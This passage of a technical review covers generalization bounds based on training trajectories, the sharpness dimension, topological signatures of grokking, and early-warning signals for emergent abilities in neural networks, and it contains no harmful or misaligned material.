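$$\sup_{w \in W} \left(R(w) - \hat{R}(w)\right) \le 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1 + K E_\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{2B}{\sqrt{n}} + 3B\sqrt{\frac{I_\infty + \log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}$$

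$E_\alpha$ is the lifetime sum of the recorded weights, and $K = 2(2L\sqrt{n}/B)^\alpha$. The total mutual information, $I_\infty$, measures how strongly the path depends on which examples were in the training set.

The lifetime sum affects the bound only through a logarithm. With 50,000 examples and α, $B$ and $L$ all equal to 1, increasing the tree's length from 3 to 3,000 raises the first term from about 0.036 to 0.049. The bound therefore differs little between networks, and it can't explain why the lifetime sum should rank them well.

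The same paper proves a similar bound for positive magnitude, which measures how many distinct points a cloud effectively contains at a given scale $s$. For two points at distance $d$, it is $2/(1+e^{-sd})$, which is close to 1 when the points nearly coincide and close to 2 when they are far apart. In larger clouds, each point has a weight that is smaller when other points are nearby, and positive magnitude is the sum of the positive weights.

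Andreeva and colleagues took networks that already fit their training data and trained each one for 5,000 more steps at 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. They used vision transformers and graph networks, and believe they were the first to test such measures on either. The table gives Kendall correlations with the gap, computed with the loss-based distance. Each value averages two comparisons, one between runs that differ only in learning rate and one between runs that differ only in batch size.

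| Network and data | Persistent homology dimension | Lifetime sum (α = 1) | Positive magnitude (s = √n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GraphSAGE, MNIST | −0.27 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The dimension's low score for ViT combines two opposite results, 0.93 when only the learning rate varied and −0.67 when only the batch size did. The lifetime sum had the right sign in both cases. But its success depended partly on the loss-based distance. With Euclidean distance, its average for ViT fell to 0.32, perhaps because the researchers had to compress the weights to store them.

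This averaging prevents a measure from scoring well just by tracking the learning rate, but it doesn't fully answer Tan and colleagues' objection. When only the learning rate varies, it may still cause the changes in both the lifetime sum and the gap. Ruling that out requires runs that differ only in their random seed.

### Replacing the mutual information

Andreeva and colleagues' bound contains a mutual information term that nobody can compute for a real network. According to *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026), mathematicians can limit this term for some idealized continuous processes but have no usable limit for the optimizers people actually use, for which it may even be infinite.

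*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a stability parameter, which measures how much the losses along the path can change when one training example changes. The new bound multiplies the cube root of this parameter by a factor that grows with the lifetime sum or positive magnitude. It limits the average over possible training sets, so it is weaker than a guarantee for one particular run.

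This made it possible to estimate such a bound. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the largest gap along the path was 7.16 percentage points in one setting, and the estimated bound was 68.47. Across eight settings and two types of network, the actual gaps ranged from 4.6 to 12.8 points and the bounds from 48 to 105. A bound above 100 points is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100. The true bounds may be higher than these estimates, because the researchers estimated stability from 500 held-out examples, whereas the theorem requires the worst case over all possible data.

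These numbers also don't test the topology of the training path. To save computation, the researchers replaced the lifetime sum with a simpler limit that depends on the number of training steps, so the differences between their bounds reflect stability.

### A region instead of a path

At the edge of stability, the weights keep moving instead of settling at a point. In the earlier example of a bowl-shaped loss, they would jump further out with every step. A real loss surface is not a perfect bowl, so the weights can move apart in some directions and still stay within a bounded region. In their 2026 paper, Tuci and colleagues study this region, called an attractor. For a given sequence of random batches, it is the set of weights that training ends up in from any starting point.

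They measure it by how one training step stretches or shrinks small distances. In the bowl, with step size $\eta$ and curvature $a$, the stretching rate is $\log|1 - \eta a|$. A step that multiplies the distance from the bottom by −1.2 has a rate of log 1.2, or about 0.18, and a factor of −0.8 gives log 0.8, or about −0.22. A network has as many rates as weights. Each is the largest value found anywhere in the region, averaged over random batches. With the rates in decreasing order, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, let $j$ be the largest number of them whose sum is still at least zero. The sharpness dimension is then

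$$\dim_S = j + \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|}$$

Suppose the rates are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5. The first three add up to 0.2 and all four to −0.3, so $j$ is 3 and the dimension is 3 + 0.2/0.5 = 3.4. A small three-dimensional volume can grow under such a step, while any four-dimensional one shrinks. If every direction shrinks, the dimension is 0.

Tuci and colleagues prove that the sharpness dimension is at least as large as the region's box-counting dimension. The bound on the largest gap in the region therefore grows with the square root of the sharpness dimension divided by the number of training examples. The proof assumes that the region exists and is bounded, that the training step is a smooth function of the weights, and that volumes grow at nearly the same long-run rate everywhere in the region. The main theorem again includes the mutual information, though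 a second version uses stability instead.

The theorem ensures only that the dimension is smaller than the number of weights, which may not be small enough for the bound to be useful. The main term of the bound is $2B\sqrt{4\dim_S \log(1/\delta)/n}$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $\dim_S$ is the dimension, $\delta$ is a small distance and $n$ is the number of training examples. With MNIST's 60,000 training examples and $\delta$ below about 0.37, this term exceeds $B$ once the dimension is above 3,750. The smallest MNIST network in the paper had 12,960 weights, so its dimension could be smaller than that and still exceed 3,750.

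### Results on MNIST and GPT-2

That network was small enough to calculate all its stretching rates exactly. Across 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the sharpness dimension correlated most strongly with the gap. The persistent homology dimensions failed, and the lifetime sums correlated only weakly. The largest stretching rate alone had a weak negative correlation, which supports the idea that the whole set of rates matters.

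The advantage was smaller in an MNIST network with 278,800 weights, where the researchers had to estimate the distribution of curvatures from random samples. When they varied the learning rate and batch size separately, a persistent homology dimension from the last 5,000 training steps scored best, followed closely by the sharpness dimension and the lifetime sums. The sharpness dimension scored best only when they compared all the runs together, which is where a confounding setting can influence the result most.

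The largest test used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. The researchers trained it from scratch on the WikiText-2 collection of Wikipedia articles, using plain stochastic gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent with momentum (which carries over part of each previous step), and AdamW. The sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap, especially in two versions that smooth the estimated curvatures. The older topological measures helped in some settings. The largest curvature, a common measure of sharpness, had a strong negative correlation with the gap under AdamW.

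The theory does not cover these GPT-2 results. The researchers calculated the stretching rates as if every optimizer took plain gradient steps, but AdamW rescales the step for each weight. They leave extending the theory to adaptive optimizers and transformers for future work.

Tan and colleagues' objection also applies to the new measure, the sharpness dimension, perhaps more strongly. The learning rate η appears in the formula for every stretching rate, so changing it changes the sharpness dimension even if the curvatures stay the same. Tuci and colleagues also tracked the measure during grokking, where the learning rate is constant within a run, but their main comparisons are between runs with different settings.

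### Ranking networks and predicting their gaps

The paper concludes that the sharpness dimension "reliably predicts generalization gaps". "Predicts" here means that it tends to rank networks in the right order. Someone with 36 versions of a vision transformer and no test data could use such a measure to pick promising ones. For ViT on CIFAR-10, the lifetime sum's overall Kendall correlation of 0.86 means that it puts about 93% of pairs in the right order. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best version has a gap of 2 points or 20, and it may not carry over to another architecture or dataset. It might also add little to what can already be predicted from the learning rate and batch size.

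If a worst-case bound is low and its assumptions hold, the generalization gap must be small, with high probability or on average, depending on the theorem. A high bound is uninformative because the actual gap may be far below it. The vision transformer, for example, had a bound of 68 points and a gap of 7. One network can also have a smaller bound than another but a larger gap.

By comparison, a test set of 10,000 pictures gives the error rate to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence and no assumptions about the training path. The trajectory measures would be most useful when test data are scarce, which is also when it is hardest to check whether the measures work.

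## Do these results help to explain a model or to foresee a sudden new ability?

Ranking networks by their generalization gap does not show how any of them gets its answers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what calculation a network's weights carry out. They often use modular addition as a test case because they know what a correct method looks like and can search the weights for it.

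### Waves in the weights

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed turns each number into an angle. For addition modulo 113, it might represent $a$ as the angle $2\pi k a/113$, where $k$ is a whole number. Adding the angles for $a$ and $b$ gives $2\pi k(a+b)/113$. Adding full turns doesn't change an angle, so a sum of 150 gives the same angle as 37, which is the right answer.

The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which form waves as $a$ runs from 0 to 112. A Fourier transform splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. The transform of such a network's weights has a few large values and is close to zero elsewhere, a pattern known as Fourier sparsity.

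Researchers had suspected that weight decay produces this pattern as it cleans up the network late in training. Prieto and colleagues could check this because their StableMax loss lets networks grok without weight decay. They found similar sparsity in the output layer of a network that had learned addition modulo 113 this way, so the sparsity doesn't seem to require weight decay. They call these results "very superficial" and did not trace how the network uses the waves.

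Researchers can analyze a network in detail and still disagree about which algorithm it uses. Prieto and colleagues mention one such dispute. Chughtai and others extended the rotation account to a wider family of mathematical operations, but Stander and others later argued that networks trained on the same tasks use a different algorithm, which sorts the elements into classes called cosets.

### Loops among the numbers

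In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) looked for the circle directly. They are a separate group from Birdal's, although two of the four are also at Imperial and three had worked on Tan and colleagues' critique of the fractal dimension. They trained transformers and simpler networks on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197. The first layer of each network assigns every number a list of 128 values, called its embedding. For modulo 197, the embeddings are 197 points in a 128-dimensional space.

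As in the work on trajectories, the researchers let a ball grow around each point, but they recorded loops as well as clusters. Points arranged in a ring form a loop once the balls touch all the way round, and the loop disappears when the balves are large enough to fill the hole. A loop's persistence is the difference between the ball sizes at which it appears and disappears. In the transformer, the persistence of the most prominent loop stayed near 0.08 during memorization. As the network generalized, this persistence rose to between 0.20 and 0.25, and the number of dimensions that the internal activations filled fell from 20–25 to about 5.

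The loop depended on generalization. When Tang and colleagues shuffled up to 10% of the training labels, the transformer still grokked and the loop still appeared. When they shuffled 20% or more, the transformer only memorized, and the correlation between loops and test accuracy mostly disappeared. No dominant loop formed on MNIST digits, a task with no circular structure.

Each point in Tang and colleagues' clouds is the embedding of a number, and all the points come from one network at one moment, whereas each point in Birdal's trajectories is a complete set of weights from a different step. The embeddings therefore give some idea of how the network organizes its inputs, which a trajectory does not. Adding the same fixed amounts to every set of weights on a trajectory would change what each network computes, but not the ordinary distances between the sets of weights or the topological measures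 based on those distances.

Finding a loop doesn't identify the algorithm either, because later layers might add the angles or just use positions on the circle to look up stored answers. Tang and colleagues describe their method as a summary of geometry that doesn't explain the mechanism. A more direct test is to remove particular waves from the network's output and see whether its answers get worse, as Nanda and colleagues did. In larger models, even the geometry may be hard to determine. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) says that a model representing more concepts than it has dimensions must let them overlap, and describes working out their arrangement as a key challenge for interpretability.

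### Tracking a jump

Developers would like to know about a model's new abilities in advance, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) calls their unpredictability a safety problem. A brief search found no public statement by Birdal on AI safety or sudden new abilities. A British doctoral training centre in "Safe and Trusted AI" supported the work behind the 2025 grokking paper, but the paper makes no claim about safety, so any use of these results for safety is an inference by others.

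The loops in Tang and colleagues' experiments would not have given any warning. In the transformer, the topology changed about 1,000 steps after test accuracy did, and in the simpler network the two changed together.

Tuci and colleagues tested the sharpness dimension on the same kind of task. They trained small networks with 32 hidden units on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, with weight decay, for 20,000 passes through the data, and computed the measure at 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. It correlated with the generalization gap about as well as the lifetime sum or better. It needs only the current weights, whereas the lifetime sum needs a stretch of the trajectory. The largest curvature and the sum of all curvatures were less stable and did worse in one of the settings.

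The curvatures changed at the same time as test accuracy jumped, and the paper's main text reports no lead time. The experiment therefore shows that the sharpness dimension tracks grokking, but not that it can give advance warning. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the generalization gap closes once in each run, and any quantity that shifts at around the same time will correlate strongly with it. Tracking grokking this way could still help someone who has no test data, because the calculation uses only training examples.

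### Signals that come earlier

A useful warning sign must appear before the jump, and must not appear in runs where no jump is coming. Many familiar quantities change too late. *ILDR* (2026), a paper on detecting grokking early, notes that the overall size of the weights usually shifts at or after the transition. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports an earlier sign in modular arithmetic. If researchers switch off random parts of the network, test accuracy varies from one trial to the next. This variation grows before grokking, but measuring it requires a test set.

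Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, used a signal that measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Xu took a step on one batch and then on another, then returned to the starting weights and took the steps in the opposite order. If each batch's gradient were the same at all weights, both orders would end at the same point. The distance between the two end points, scaled by the step sizes, reflects the curvature of the loss.

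Xu trained small transformers to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions and to track how deeply parentheses are nested. The signal rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 command runs that grokked and in all 15 parenthesis runs that did. For a command run that groks at step 10,000, Xu's fitted curve puts the rise about 7,800 steps earlier. The useful warning may be shorter, because Xu dates grokking from when test accuracy reaches 98%, and accuracy may start climbing well before then. Only one run in each set failed to grok, which is too few to show how often the signal gives a false alarm.

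Howe tested for false alarms directly, using networks that could not acquire induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "red cat" and then another "red", a model with this ability predicts "cat". Induction relies on a previous-token head, a component that links each word to the one before it.

Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head passed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs passed it in almost the same order that they developed induction (a Spearman correlation of 0.977). Ranking the runs by training loss worked equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, unchanged, on newly trained networks. The predicted range, 300 steps wide, contained the true time in all 10 runs of a wider network and in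 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language, with no false alarms.

The same signal failed completely on a language that Howe designed to trigger false alarms. In this language, using the previous word helps with ordinary prediction, so the head forms whether or not induction follows. The signal gave a false alarm in all 10 networks that could not learn induction. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying, and this combined rule gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice.

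The warning time also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the interval between the alarm and the ability 2.3 times as long, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with a ratio. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the ability.

A general-purpose probe that used no labels did worse in Howe's grokking experiments. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but in a follow-up test it raised false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure, and it turned out to be detecting mostly Howe's own changes to the training. The sharpness dimension is a different measure, but it faces the same difficulty. Tuci and colleagues plot only runs that grokked, so their plots don't show how the sharpness dimension behaves in a network that never groks. Howe's successful forecasts also depended on knowing which component the ability needs,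 and the shape of a training path doesn't show that.

### Sudden abilities in language models

Howe found that the previous-token head also formed before induction in three families of public language models (Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2). But the Pythia models came from one run per configuration, and induction appeared at the same point in all five that Howe examined, so these models can't show whether the method would predict differences between individual runs.

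Researchers also disagree about how sudden new abilities are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the argument of Schaeffer and others that many apparent jumps between smaller and larger models come from the choice of metric. Suppose a model must get ten words in a row right, and its chance of getting each word right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%. If the words are independent, its chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%, which looks sudden even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

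Some changes during training do seem abrupt and partly random. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the initial weights affect when abilities such as copying a string appear. Transplanting a learned attention pattern (which determines what earlier text the model draws on) into an earlier version of the model made the ability appear sooner. This suggests that learning the pattern is the bottleneck, and it fits Howe's finding that a component can be an early sign of an ability.

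The order in which skills emerge may be easier to predict than the timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and finds that skills emerge in a fairly consistent order, even across model families and training data. Developers could use this order to check whether a model is learning skills earlier than expected, at least for skills they already know to test.

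### Rounding errors in larger networks

Softmax Collapse can occur outside modular arithmetic. Prieto and colleagues produced it with 200 MNIST training images by making the initial weights 100 times larger. Without weight decay, it eventually affected every training example and stopped further improvement on the test set. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues saw slingshot spikes without weight decay in all 20 runs across four kinds of network, but none in ResNet18. When they trained one of the networks on batches of 256 images, about half the examples had collapsed after a million steps, but no spikes occurred. The other examples still had normal gradients, which kept Adam's steps from becoming too large.

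Liu and colleagues also trained a GPT-style language model with 110 million parameters on web text. Each training step used about 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 4,000 of them, or 3%, had a loss of exactly zero. Many of these were predictable parts of stock phrases, such as "org" in "example.org".

Higher precision made the logits grow more, the opposite of what the image experiments suggested. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 when Liu and colleagues computed the loss in float32 and 498 when they used float64. They attribute this to the uneven frequency of words. Common words pull the output vectors and the features in a shared direction, and the two reinforce each other. Rounding error pushes the vectors and features in opposite directions, which partly holds back the growth. Removing the average output vector stabilized the logits.

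Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a higher mean logit does not necessarily indicate greater confidence. It can still cause rounding errors in low precision, because bf16 values near 498 are spaced 2 apart.

Prieto and colleagues tried their two remedies on standard tasks, using a ResNet18 for images and GPT-2 Small for text. The baselines included weight decay. The table shows test accuracy, except for ImageNet, where it shows validation accuracy. For WikiText-103, a prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the model's top five.

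| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 87.2% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| StableMax | 87.0% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 51.9% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% | 59.6% |

StableMax lowered the score by 3.5 points on ImageNet and 8.6 on WikiText-103. ⊥Grad, which removes the part of each update that only rescales the weights, raised the score by 2.7 points on CIFAR-100 but lowered it slightly on the two larger datasets. The results give little reason to adopt StableMax for ordinary training.

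They don't settle whether rounding errors matter there, because StableMax also changes the loss function. The repaired loss from Barron and colleagues would be a fairer test, but their experiments use only modular arithmetic, and they write that the extreme margins they studied are "uncommon in standard large-scale training". Liu and colleagues consider rounding more important and want any analysis of long training runs to account for it. They observed the collapse in a language model with 4,000 tokens, but did not show that it kept the model from learning anything.
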